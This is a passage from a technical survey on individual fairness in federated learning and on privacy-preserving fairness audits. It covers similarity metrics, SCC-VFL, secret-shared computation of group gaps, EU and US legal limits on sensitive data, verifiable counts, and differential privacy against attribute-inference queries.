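where the matrix $W$ determines how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn $W$ from questions of the form "is person $i$ more similar to $j$ or to $k$?" They assume that answers are noisy. Their algorithm makes a first estimate by a spectral method, then improves it by gradient descent, and they prove that it converges quickly to the true distance. In their experiments, fairness under the learned distance was enough to give similar fairness under the true one.

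This suits a federation quite well because the panel can answer questions about invented patients, and the resulting formula applies to any pair, including pairs at different hospitals. But the hospitals must describe patients in the same units. If each standardises eye pressure by its own average, two identical patients could appear to be one unit apart. For example, if both hospitals have a standard deviation of 4, a reading of 24 becomes 2.0 at a hospital with an average of 16 and 1.0 at one with an average of 20.

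In a vertical split, each party can compute only part of the distance between two people. Suppose two customers are 0.1 apart on a bank's features, so the bank alone would consider them close neighbours, but 0.5 apart on a shop's features. If $W$ has no terms that combine the two parties' features, the squared distances add, and the full distance is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.25}$, or about 0.51.

Learning a similarity metric from human judgements assumes that people's errors cancel out. Fleisher objects that these judgements are often biased in the same direction, in which case a larger panel makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. A second objection is that some tasks involve values that cannot be traded off on one scale, so similarity cannot be expressed as a single number.

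Different hospitals' panels may also disagree, and Shah calculates how much further scores may then have to move. Shah's method uses judgments about which pairs of people should be compared and how large a difference in their scores is acceptable. For example, four patients have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One panel wants the first two patients to be within 1/6 of each other, and also the last two. Another panel wants the middle two within 1/6. Either standard alone can be met by moving each score by at most 1/12, but meeting both requires moving some by 1/4, three times as much. For $n$ people the factor can reach $n - 1$ in the worst case, because small limits on neighbouring pairs add up to a tight limit on the whole group. Shah gives conditions that keep the factor lower.

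### Training with individual fairness in mind

Papers on federated learning use "individual fairness" to mean several different things. In *GIFAIR-FL* (Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar, 2021), the individuals are the parties, so the term means client fairness, which requires only that accuracy vary little from party to party.

*Improve individual fairness in federated learning via adversarial training* (2023) defines a model as fair to individual people if its predictions withstand certain changes to sensitive information. In adversarial training, each party uses its own records to search for changes that disturb the model's predictions, then trains the model to resist them. No party needs another's records, because the method compares each person's record only with altered versions of itself. On two real datasets, the method improved both individual and group fairness. The two banks' problem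 could still arise if the parties later adapt the model.

In *When the Server Steps In*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured neighbour consistency directly. Their method, EquFL, adds a fairness correction at the server after each round of averaging. The table gives the average difference between the prediction for a person or image and the predictions for its neighbours, so lower is better. The first four datasets contain US census records divided among 51 parties, and the two image datasets have ten parties each.

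| Dataset | Federated averaging | "Gaussian" baseline | EquFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| Health, by sex | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.136 |
| Income, by race | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.451 | 0.430 | 0.079 |

EquFL did best on all six, although most of its gains on census data are modest. The Gaussian baseline in the middle column is a reason for caution. It presumably replaces the correction with random noise, yet it achieved most of EquFL's improvement on the first income dataset. On the income data with race as the attribute, it improved consistency by 22% while the demographic parity gap rose from 0.21 to 0.27. A change unrelated to fairness can evidently improve the consistency score. The large gain on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about fairness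 to people, because the dataset contains photographs of objects and the sensitive attribute was simply whether the class number was odd or even.

### SCC-VFL: changing the attribute in a vertical split

In a vertical split, even the hypothetical comparison is difficult, since no party has all of a person's features. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, SCC-VFL (selective counterfactual consistency for vertical federated learning). In the paper's example, a bank has a young applicant's account history, an employer has her income records and a credit bureau has her risk indicators. The question is whether the decision would change if she were older.

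The answer depends on what else would change with her age. SCC-VFL gives every feature one of three roles.

- *Non-descendants* are features that age does not affect. In the example these are the loan's amount and duration, and they stay fixed.
- *Permitted mediators* are features that age affects and that the lender may legitimately use, such as employment tenure and credit history. They change to values that are plausible for an older applicant.
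- *Impermissible proxies* are features that age affects and that the lender should not rely on, here housing status and number of dependents.

A trusted holder of the age data makes a noisy sketch of it, which is used to suggest roles for features without revealing anyone's age. For each feature, the holder counts how many younger and older people fall into each range of values, limits the size of the resulting table and adds Gaussian noise. Each party then tests which of its own features the sketch helps to predict. Those features are candidates for one of the two roles that depend on age. Wasif and colleagues want a board of regulators, experts and affected people to make the final choice, record its reasons and hear appeals.

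Training then works as follows.

1. A small generative model at each party produces an "older" version of every applicant by editing the mediators. It copies the non-descendants exactly and leaves the proxies as they are.
2. Each party turns both versions into lists of numbers (representations) and sends these to the server, which combines them across parties and makes a prediction for each version.
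3. The server penalises the model for differences between the two predictions, as well as for ordinary errors.
4. A second small model at each party tries to recover the sensitive attribute from the proxies and non-descendants, and training pushes the representations to make this harder.

Wasif and colleagues tested the method on German Credit (about 1,000 records, with age under 25 as the sensitive attribute), a heart disease dataset (about 300 records, with sex) and COMPAS records of violent reoffending (about 6,000 records, with race). They divided each dataset's features among three parties and averaged the results over 30 runs. In half of the tests, the distribution of the sensitive attribute differed between the training and test data.

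| Dataset | Attribute mix in test data | Flip rate, four baselines | Flip rate, SCC-VFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Same | 0.68–1.56% | 0.09% |
| German Credit | Shifted | 6.24–8.22% | 0.12% |
| Heart disease | Same | 9.13–12.60% | 2.11% |
| Heart disease | Shifted | 0.83–15.21% | 0.05% |
| COMPAS | Same | 0.55–0.66% | 0.02% |
| COMPAS | Shifted | 0.34–0.57% | 0.02% |

SCC-VFL had the lowest flip rate every time. Its accuracy was about one percentage point below the best baseline on German Credit, slightly below it on COMPAS, and above it on heart disease. The flip rates are based on small counts. A German Credit test set has about 300 people, so a rate of 0.09% means roughly one flip in every four runs.

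The comparison also favors SCC-VFL because the baselines use different edits. One changes all features, and another shuffles the mediators at random. For one applicant in the paper, the baseline that changes all features moved the mediators about twice as far as SCC-VFL did. Smaller edits cause fewer flips regardless of the model.

It is also unclear which part of the method produces the stability. On German Credit, removing the penalty for differing predictions raised the flip rate from 0.11% to 0.63% in one experiment. In another, the flip rate was zero even with the penalty's weight set to zero. Removing the term that keeps the generator's edits plausible raised the rate from zero to 0.93%. This suggests that much of the stability comes from gentle edits, and perhaps less of it from a fairer model.

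A deeper problem is that the edited version keeps the original proxies. If a lender relied heavily on housing status, that reliance would cause no flips, because the "older" applicant has the same housing status. Step 4 is meant to limit such reliance, but the flip rate cannot show whether it has. The treatment of mediators is also odd, because they are allowed to influence the decision but the model is penalized when they do. Wasif and colleagues answer that they aim to prevent brittle decisions under small, plausible edits, without removing all of the mediators' influence.

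The roles in the experiments came from fixed percentages of a statistical ranking, and no board reviewed them. On German Credit, the ranking classified employment history as an impermissible proxy, although the paper's worked example permits employment tenure. A board that assigned different roles could get a different flip rate from the same model.

In a larger test on 60,000 Californian census records, with race as the attribute and income as the label, SCC-VFL cut the flip rate from 0.79% to 0.20% but barely changed the demographic parity gap, which went from 0.582 to 0.577. The model's decisions hardly ever changed when race was hypothetically changed, yet the selection rates of two racial groups differed by 58 percentage points. Wasif and colleagues recommend auditing group gaps alongside the flip rate.

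Their privacy guarantee covers only the noisy sketch. If $\sigma$ is the amount of noise relative to the limit on the table's size, releasing the table for one feature has a privacy budget of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sqrt{2 \ln (1.25 / \delta)} .$$

With $\sigma = 5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the privacy budget for one feature's table is about 0.97. Every person appears in every feature's table, so by simple addition 20 features could use a budget of about 19, and each refresh of the roles uses more. The paper limits the number of refreshes and leaves the full accounting to future work.

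The representations, gradients and model weights have no such guarantee, and the representations still leak some information about age group. In an attack on the German Credit dataset, a classifier trained on them predicted the age group correctly 57.9% of the time, compared with about 62% for the baselines and 50% for random guessing.

### When everyone is treated equally badly

Fleisher's main objection is that similar treatment can be uniformly bad. A system that advises a college to reject every applicant treats similar people similarly, since it treats everyone the same. So does a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and then adds the same unjustified increase to every score. Capable applicants and low-risk defendants could rightly call these systems unfair. In Fleisher's view, similar treatment is at best a necessary condition for fairness, so it is one tool among several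 rather than a definition of fairness.

Something similar happens by accident when organisations anonymise data. Arcolezi and colleagues studied *k-anonymity*, which makes records coarser until each one has the same identifying features as at least $k - 1$ others. On the Adult census data, the differences between similar people's predictions fell almost to zero with $k$ of 10 or more, largely because the coarser records made people look alike. But at $k = 100$, the equal opportunity gap between the sexes had risen from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. They warn against presenting such an improvement in individual fairness as more equitable treatment.

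Defenders of the condition can reasonably reply that it was meant to be used with a loss function. Dwork and colleagues include one in their paper because, as they observe, treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition. If the loss for rejecting a capable applicant is high, a model that rejects everyone has a higher total loss than one that admits capable applicants and still treats similar people similarly. But this depends on the choice of loss function, and in their framework the organisation that uses the model may supply it. A college that wanted to reject everyone could choose a loss that favours doing so.

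Group gaps have the same weakness because they are all zero for a model that rejects everyone. An auditor can expose such a model by reporting its selection rate and true positive rate alongside any fairness metric. Detecting the inflated risk scores requires a different check, strict calibration, which they fail even if the increase was applied evenly.

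## Computing gaps when no one may see the sensitive attribute

The hospitals could add up their counts because each had recorded its patients' sex. The organisation that runs a model often has no record of people's race, religion or disability, and European law may forbid it from creating one. An auditor can still compute a gap if each person's attribute is split between two organisations so that neither can read it alone, and the two do the arithmetic together.

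### Who has the attribute

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. The participants worked on or near algorithmic fairness, mostly at for-profit technology companies. Nearly every company that gathered its own data knew its users' gender and age, but few had direct access to data on race, except in employment, healthcare and some financial services. One participant from a social media company said that at every assessment "people ask, 'Where's race?'" Outside consultants and firms that sell models to other businesses usually had very little sensitive data.

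When a company lacks the sensitive attribute, people could disclose it to a trusted third party, as Veale and Binns proposed in 2017. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) objects that people may worry about hackers stealing the data from the third party, and that the company has to show the third party its model. The paper instead proposes splitting each attribute between the company and a regulator, and the methods below grew out of this proposal. If people will not give the attribute to anyone, an auditor can only guess it.

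### What the law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, but the GDPR's general rules still cover them. A glaucoma diagnosis is health data, so a hospital's true labels fall under Article 9 even when the sensitive attribute does not.

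One exception is explicit consent, which a person must give freely. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, consider it the only exception likely to cover fairness monitoring of a system already in use. They argue that an employer generally can't rely on it, because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. Consent is more likely to be valid if an independent organisation asks for the data, the employer has no part in collecting them, and applicants already know whether they got the job.

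Separately, the original Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, including hiring systems, process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must use state-of-the-art privacy protection and may not pass the data to other parties, which raises the question of whether a random-looking share of an attribute counts as the data. The permission covers datasets for training, validation and testing, so a provider could use it to test a model before launch. According to He and colleagues, it does not extend to monitoring the system's decisions afterwards, even though Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in use.

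The Digital Omnibus amended the Act from 27 July 2026. The proposal, as He and colleagues describe it, extended the permission to deployers (the organisations that use a system) and to systems that are not high-risk, but still only for training, validation and testing data. Its scope was under negotiation when they wrote, so the adopted wording needs checking before anyone relies on it for monitoring. The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

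In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex on an application for a credit card or car loan. But lenders must ask when someone applies for a mortgage to buy or refinance their main home. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they applied in person, the lender must note their race and sex from their appearance or surname as far as it can. A US bank can therefore calculate racial gaps in its mortgage decisions from its own records, but usually not in its credit card decisions.

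### Guessing the attribute

Some companies estimate race from other data, but Andrus and colleagues found that they rarely used these estimates. One concern was that privacy law might require a company to show people what it had inferred about them.

Wrong guesses about the sensitive attribute also distort the measured gap. Suppose two groups are the same size, a model selects 50% of one and 30% of the other, and the guess is wrong for a random 20% of each. The selection rates then appear to be 46% and 34%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

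Errors in guessing the sensitive attribute can exaggerate the gap when they are related to the decision. Suppose a bank approves 60% of applicants from a rich district and 20% from a poor one, whatever their race. The rich district is home to 70 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, and the rest live in the poor district. The true approval rates are 48% for white applicants and 32% for Black applicants, a gap of 16 points. An auditor who assumes that everyone in the rich district is white and everyone in the poor district is Black will report a gap of 40 points.

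### Arithmetic on split values

In *Blind Justice*, each person splits their own attribute into two shares. Suppose 1 stands for a woman and 0 for a man, and all arithmetic wraps around at 11. A woman's browser picks 5 at random and sends it to the regulator, then sends 7 to the hospital. The shares add up to 12, which wraps to 1. The hospital learns nothing from its 7, because a man whose browser had picked 4 would have sent it the same number.

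Each organisation can *add* its shares without communicating with the other. Suppose a man's shares are 4 and 7, and a second woman's are 9 and 3. The hospital adds its three shares, 7 + 4 + 9 = 20, which wraps to 9. The regulator adds 5 + 7 + 3 = 15, which wraps to 4. Together these make 13, which wraps to 2, the number of women. If both organisations may know whom the model flagged, they can count the flagged women by adding only the shares of flagged patients.

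*Multiplying* is harder. If the flag is secret too, the organisations must multiply the attribute by the flag. The product is 1 only for a flagged woman. Suppose the first woman's flag is 1, with shares of 3 at the hospital and 9 at the regulator. If each organisation multiplies its own two shares and they add the results, they get 7 × 3 + 5 × 9 = 66, which wraps to 0 instead of 1. A standard protocol computes the correct product using random numbers prepared in advance.

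1. Before the audit, the organisations obtain shares of two random numbers, $u$ and $v$, and of their product $w$. Neither organisation knows the numbers themselves. Here $u$ = 4, $v$ = 6 and $w$ = 24, which wraps to 2. The hospital's shares are 1, 8 and 5, and the regulator's are 3, 9 and 8.
2. Each organisation subtracts its share of $u$ from its share of the attribute $x$, and its share of $v$ from its share of the flag $f$. They exchange the results and learn that $d = x - u$ is 8 and $e = f - v$ is 6. Because $u$ and $v$ are random and secret, these differences reveal nothing about the woman.
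3. Each organisation computes its share of the product from the identity

$$x f = w + d\,v + e\,u + d\,e .$$

The hospital gets 5 + 8 × 8 + 6 × 1 + 8 × 6 = 123, which wraps to 2. The regulator leaves out the last term, which must be counted only once, and gets 8 + 8 × 9 + 6 × 3 = 98, which wraps to 10. The new shares add up to 12, which wraps to 1.

The organisations add these products over all patients, use another joint protocol to divide the totals into each group's rate, and subtract one rate from the other. They combine their shares only after the subtraction, so the gap is the only result they see. In practice, the numbers wrap at $2^{64}$ instead of 11 so that large counts fit.

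Kilbertus and colleagues used these methods to certify that a model meets a limit on the ratio of the groups' selection rates. Certification took less than a second on each of five datasets, the largest with 65,536 people. Training a logistic regression model under the same limit took between 1 and 111 minutes on a laptop. The certificate is approximate because the protocol limits the covariance between the attribute and the model's score instead of the ratio. The regulator sees everyone's other data, including the true labels. Kilbertus and colleagues estimate that hiding this data too would double the computation.

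### PrivFair's protocol for equalised odds

*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) hides both the audit data and the model. A company wants to keep its model secret, and an investigator has test records with true labels and sensitive attributes. Each splits its input into secret shares held by two or three servers. For a yes-or-no model, the servers then take the following steps, keeping every value in shares.

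1. They run the model on each record to get a prediction.
2. For each person they obtain three values, each 0 or 1: the true label $g$, the prediction $p$ and the attribute $a$.
3. They compute four products by joint multiplication: $gp$, $ga$, $pa$ and $gpa$.
4. They derive every type of outcome from these by addition and subtraction. For the group with $a = 1$, a true positive is $gpa$, a false negative is $ga - gpa$, a false positive is $pa - gpa$, and a true negative is $a - ga - pa + gpa$. For the other group, a true positive is $gp - gpa$, a false positive is $p - pa - gp + gpa$, and so on.
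5. They add up each outcome over all records and divide jointly to get the two true positive rates and the two false positive rates. They send their shares of these four rates to the investigator, who combines them.

For a healthy woman whom the model flags, $g$ is 0 while $p$ and $a$ are 1. Of the four products only $pa$ is 1, so she adds one to the women's false positives and nothing to any other total. The formulas in step 4 keep the number of multiplications down to four per person, which matters because multiplication requires the servers to communicate. (The published pseudocode mixes up the two groups' running totals in two lines, evidently a misprint.)

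With more than two classes, the servers repeat steps 2 to 5 for each class against all the others. The servers never see the rates or even the number of people in each class. The investigator sees the four rates, not just the gap.

The running time depends mostly on the model and on how far the servers trust each other.

| Audit | Servers | If servers follow the protocol | If a server may break it |
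|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, credit scoring, 200 people | 2 | 3.3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Demographic parity, credit scoring, 200 people | 3 | 1.4 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Equalised odds, emotion recognition, 56 images | 2 | 98 minutes | 11.9 hours |
| Equalised odds, emotion recognition, 56 images | 3 | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |

Three servers are faster because the protocol can assume that at most one of them is dishonest, while a two-server protocol must protect each server from the other. The servers spent all but 229 seconds of the 11.9 hours classifying the images with a neural network of 1.48 million weights. Hospitals that are allowed to run the joint model on their own machines avoid nearly all of this computation, since they can classify their patients normally and use the protocol only to compute the metric.

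### A protocol for monitoring hiring

He, Baranowska and colleagues designed a protocol that moves data in five steps to check a hiring system after deployment. The team included lawyers, computer scientists and staff of a European job platform with over 10 million candidates. The employer has the applications, the model's scores and the hiring outcomes, while a trusted third party, such as a research centre or a charity, collects the sensitive attributes. The model's developer sets up the system and has to act on the results.

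1. The employer's website sends each applicant to a page that the third party runs, along with a pseudonymous code that will later match the two organisations' records.
2. The applicant gives their attributes or declines. The third party turns an answer into a number and enters −1 for anyone who declines.
3. It adds a random number to this value, sends the result to the employer, keeps the negative of the random number as its own share, and deletes the original answer.
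4. The two organisations compare the shared values with each group's number, leave out everyone with −1, and calculate the metrics jointly.
5. The employer's dashboard shows only results for whole groups.

The employer receives a share for everyone, so it cannot tell who declined. But the third party briefly sees each answer before splitting it. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid this by letting people split their own answers. If the two organisations combined their shares, they could recover every applicant's attribute. The paper's legal argument depends on asking applicants for the attribute after they know the outcome, but in its technical description they go to the third party as soon as they have applied.

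On synthetic data with 10 to 10,000 candidates, the results of the secret computation differed from those of an ordinary one by about one part in a billion, because it rounds numbers differently. The platform then ran the system on 1,778,532 real applications to 8,429 job offers, which took about 46 minutes on a computing cluster. A data scientist spent about five months building the system, mostly on preparing data and designing the dashboard.

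This trial tested the software more than the arrangement between organisations. The platform itself acted as the third party, so one company held both sets of shares and nothing passed between independent organisations. The trial used only age and gender, which candidates had already supplied voluntarily, and did not ask anyone for special category data.

Even an accurate calculation can give the wrong gap if the people who disclose their sex are unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and the employer shortlists 300 of the women and 400 of the men. Half of the shortlisted men and half of the rejected men tell the third party their sex. Among women, 60% of those shortlisted do so, but only 30% of those rejected. The data then contain 180 shortlisted and 210 rejected women, a shortlisting rate of 46%, compared with 40% for men. Women appear to be 6 points ahead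 when they are actually 10 points behind.

Asking applicants after they know the outcome makes their consent more credible, but it also lets the outcome affect who answers. He and colleagues leave open how strong this effect is. They suggest giving more weight to the kinds of applicants who rarely answer. In the example, weighting by outcome still puts women about 6 points ahead, because willingness to answer depends on sex and outcome together. They also suggest reporting the full range of gaps that the missing answers allow. Here that range runs from women being 48 points behind to 55 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

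Equal opportunity also requires a label for who was qualified. Nobody can review millions of applications by hand, so a platform may have to use its own matching scores as labels. If those scores are too low for qualified women, any wrongly labeled unqualified are left out of the metric.

### Whether people would share their data

The protocol needs volunteers. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries under the GDPR and analysed 795 of the responses. The survey recruited 300 participants specifically from non-white groups because the first batch was mostly white. In the final sample, 60% were white, 54% were men and 74% had a university education.

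Participants first read an illustrated explanation of biased hiring systems and secret computation, and had to answer three questions about it correctly. They then chose five times between two versions of a protocol, with the option of picking neither. The versions differed in seven features, such as the payment, where the data was stored and what kinds of data were collected. Finally, participants ranked the features by importance and rated the options for each.

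People ranked privacy protection as most important and payment as least important, but payment had the most influence on their choices, at 23.6% of the total, followed by the place of storage (20.3%) and the fairness goal (19.2%). Privacy protection accounted for 15.1%.

The ratings below are averages on a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable), so a rating of 77 does not mean that 77% of people would share their data.

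| Feature | Less acceptable option | More acceptable option |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Anonymised and encrypted: 76 | Also split between organisations: 86 |
| Storage | Specialised company: 57 | Research centre: 77 |
| Who monitors | Developer of the hiring system: 64 | Auditor or regulator: 74 |
| Payment | None: 40 | $5 gift card: 80 |
| Data collected | Demographics only: 67 | Also hiring decisions and qualifications: 75 |
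| Use | Evaluating the system: 72 | Also developing it: 79 |

The last two rows are surprising because people preferred to share more data for wider use. He and colleagues suspect that participants saw this as a larger contribution to fairness, but they did not test this explanation.

The preference for research centres over companies supports the choice of third party in the hiring protocol. Payment may be the easiest way to attract volunteers, but a large payment could undermine freely given consent. Payment would also change who takes part. The $5 card appealed more to men than to other participants (82 against 78) and more to people under 45 than to older ones (81 against 74).

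Non-white participants were more willing than white participants to accept basic protection (80 versus 74) and storage by a company (61 versus 54). This is mildly encouraging for audits that need enough minority participants. But every choice was hypothetical, and the participants came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they may care more about payment than most applicants do.

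### Proving that the counts are right

Because secret computation hides each party's counts, the other parties would have no way to notice if one sent a wrong number, whether by accident or to look fairer than it is. PrivFair's stricter settings guard against servers that break the protocol, but not against an investigator or a hospital that enters false data.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* addresses part of this problem with a system called CryptoFair-FL. Each party encrypts its counts, a server adds them without decrypting them, and a minimum number of parties must cooperate to decrypt the total. To catch impossible counts, each party also publishes a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof.

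A *commitment* fixes a number without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. For a count $s$ and a secret random number $r$, the party publishes

$$C = g^{s} h^{r} \bmod q ,$$

where $g$, $h$ and the prime $q$ are public. The random $r$ hides the count, and with suitably large numbers the party cannot later find another count that fits the same $C$. Commitments to separate counts multiply into a commitment to their sum. With tiny numbers, $g$ = 2, $h$ = 3 and $q$ = 23, a hospital with a count of 4 and $r$ = 7 publishes 9. Another with a count of 3 and $r$ = 2 publishes 3. The product is 27, which wraps to 4, and a commitment to 7 with $r$ = 9 is also 4.

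A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else. In CryptoFair-FL, the statement is that the committed count lies between zero and the party's number of records. If a party's proof fails, the protocol stops and identifies that party.

This stops a hospital with 500 patients from claiming that it flagged 900 women, or −20. But if the hospital flagged 40 women and commits to 60, its proof is still valid. In the published algorithms, a party commits to its exact count but encrypts a version with added noise, and no step proves that the two match. These two weaknesses make the system less verifiable than the paper's title claims.

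One round of verification took 13 seconds with 10 parties and about three minutes with 100. The paper compares the three minutes with 25 hours for a simple encrypted method, but that method has every party check every other, which isn't needed to add up counts. The paper also reports a "computational overhead" of 2.3 times ordinary federated averaging. This figure matches the increase in data sent per round in a test with 50 parties, from 4.7 to 10.8 gigabytes. Most of that increase came from hiding the model updates, since secure aggregation without a fairness check already needed 9.4 gigabytes.

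A stronger proof would show that a party had run the agreed model on a committed set of records and counted the results correctly. *Fairis* suggests either such a proof or resampling and rechecking the reported scores. It also points out that authenticating the sender is not enough, because an authenticated sender can still report a wrong number.

A proof that the calculation was done correctly does not show that the records are accurate. It would not have revealed that the hospital counted suspected cases of glaucoma as confirmed ones. To find that error, an auditor has to check a sample of patient files. Similarly, Kilbertus and colleagues note that one advantage of letting the regulator see the non-sensitive data is that it can check whether they are correct.

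A company could also pass the audit with one model and use another to make decisions. In *Blind Justice*, the regulator therefore keeps a cryptographic hash of the certified model, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the model. Someone who has been refused a loan can challenge the decision. The company then enters its certified model into a joint computation, which checks the model against the hash and tests whether it gives the same decision. This catches a substituted model only when someone challenges a decision that the certified model would not have made.

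### What happens when a party is excluded

If one party's numbers look wrong, the simplest response is to leave it out, but this also removes its people from the result. In the earlier example of three hospitals, hospital 1 might look suspicious because its detection rates are much lower than the others'. It also treats 80 of the network's 100 women with glaucoma. Without it, the model detects 16 of 20 women and 81 of 90 men with the disease, and the equal opportunity gap falls from 28.5 points to 10. If hospital 1's numbers were accurate, excluding it would hide most of the gap.

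*Fairis* tested several ways of weighting parties during training, using three parties, one of which was deliberately biased. On Taiwanese credit data, FairFed reduced the biased party's weight to zero, so its customers no longer influenced the model. The paper's own method gives party $k$ a weight proportional to $\eta - F_k$, where $F_k$ is the party's local equal opportunity gap and $\eta$ is slightly more than 1. Since a gap cannot exceed 1, every party keeps some weight. The biased party kept 4.8% of the total weight, compared with 33.3% under equal weighting.

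This rule assumes that parties report their gaps honestly, so it does not remove the need for proof. It also works only if the biased party stands out. On the Adult census data, the honest parties also had large gaps, and in the milder tests *Fairis* gave the biased party slightly more than a third of the weight.

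## What a published gap reveals about individuals, and how noise protects them

Secret-shared computation hides everyone's sensitive attribute while two organisations calculate a gap, but the gap they publish is exact. Anyone who knows how the model treated each person can sometimes work out one person's attribute from it. To prevent this, an auditor can add noise to the result (central differential privacy), or people can add noise to their own answers (local differential privacy), which reduces accuracy much more.

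### One changed decision gives away one person's group

Banks often separate the people who build a model from the people who are allowed to see applicants' race. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023) ask what the builders can still learn about applicants' race. The builders know every test applicant's features and decisions, and can ask a compliance team for the demographic parity gap of any model.

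Suppose the test set has 60 white and 40 Black applicants, and the compliance team reports the white approval rate minus the Black one. The builders submit a model, then a second one that makes the same decisions except that it approves one applicant whom the first refused. The gap rises by 1/60 (1.7 percentage points) if she is white and falls by 1/40 (2.5 points) if she is Black, so the direction of the change reveals her race. The second request looks normal because the two models are almost equally accurate.

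Leaving out the gap's sign helps very little. A model that approves only one person has a gap of 1/60 or 1/40, depending on that person's race. If the groups were the same size, the builders could submit models that approve two people, because the gap is zero only when the two belong to different groups. The builders could then sort everyone into two groups, and knowing one person's race would tell them which group is which. An equal opportunity gap exposes fewer people, because it depends only on those whose true label is positive.

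Repeated queries expose everyone. For model $i$, let $h_i(x_j)$ be its decision on person $j$. The gap is then a weighted sum of decisions,

$$\text{gap}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} h_i(x_j)\, v_j, \qquad v_j = \begin{cases} 1/N_1 & \text{if } j \text{ is in group 1} \\ -1/N_0 & \text{if } j \text{ is in group 0,} \end{cases}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the group sizes. The builders know the gap and the decisions, so each model gives them one equation in the unknown $v_j$. With $n$ people, $n$ independent equations reveal every attribute, and $n - 1$ are enough because the group sizes settle the last one. For the 100 applicants, that means 99 queries.

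When one group is small, the builders need fewer queries. They can assume that everyone belongs to the large group, then look for the smallest set of corrections that explains the reported gaps. This technique, compressed sensing, needs a number of queries proportional to $N_0 \log(n/N_0)$. Hamman and colleagues tried it on 100 people from the Adult census data, about ten of them Black. They made the models by adding small random amounts to one model's scores, which left the average accuracy at 86%. Forty queries recovered everyone's race, and 400 queries were enough for 1,000 people. On German Credit, where 310 of the 1,000 people are women, 800 queries recovered everyone's sex, so the technique reduces the number of queries even when the minority group is fairly large.

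Reporting the gap in every round of training produces the same kind of equations without anyone having to request extra gaps. A hundred rounds yield a hundred gaps, each for a slightly different model tested on the same people. Late in training, few decisions change between rounds, and if only one does, the change in the gap reveals that person's group. If two of the applicants go from refusal to approval, the gap changes by +3.3 points when both are white, −0.8 when one is, and −5 when neither is.

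In a horizontal split, the server has the models but not the features of the people in the test set, so it could not do this alone. A company could, if it tests each round's model on customers whose features it knows.

Rounding is not a reliable defence. In groups of 60,000 and 40,000 people, one decision moves the gap by less than 0.003 points, which rounding to a tenth of a point usually hides. But if the exact gap is close to a rounding boundary, one decision can change the rounded figure, and the builders can move the gap close to a boundary by changing decisions for people whose group they already know. A minimum group size of 30 would not have stopped the attack on the 100 applicants either. LinkedIn's system for measuring racial gaps, described in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, therefore combines minimum group sizes with legal approval of measurements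 and a ban on some of them.

### Noise on the counts

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does not depend on guessing the attack. The usual method for a count is the *Laplace mechanism*, which adds a random number $z$ with probability density

$$\frac{1}{2s}\, e^{-|z|/s} .$$

The scale $s$ sets the size of the noise, and half of all draws are within $0.69s$ of zero. If one person can change the count by at most 1, they can change the probability of any published value by at most a factor of $e^{1/s}$. Choosing $s = 1/\varepsilon$ therefore gives a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$.

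In the bank, only race is secret, so the compliance team can add noise to two counts, approved Black applicants and refused Black applicants. The builders already know how many people the model approved in total, so they can subtract to get the counts for white applicants. Changing one person's race changes only one of the two noisy counts, by 1, so noise with scale $1/\varepsilon$ is enough for both.

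Suppose the model approves 20 of the 40 Black applicants and 30 of the 60 white ones. If noise changes the approvals to 21 and 29 and leaves the refusals at 20 and 30, the published rates are 21/41 for Black applicants and 29/59 for white ones. The published gap is then about 2 points in favour of Black applicants, although the true gap is zero, and an error of that size is enough to hide one changed decision.

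If the decisions and labels are secret too, the auditor has to add noise to every count. The scale of the noise depends on which changes to the data the guarantee covers. Adding or removing a person changes one count by 1, but changing a person's group lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, which requires twice the noise for the same privacy budget.

How much this matters to an audit depends mostly on how many people it covers. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and the other predicting public health coverage in New York. They added Laplace noise to each racial group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions. They judged the gaps reliable at a budget of 0.05 when the audit covered more than 5,000 people, but the budget had to be about 0.5 when it covered 1,000.

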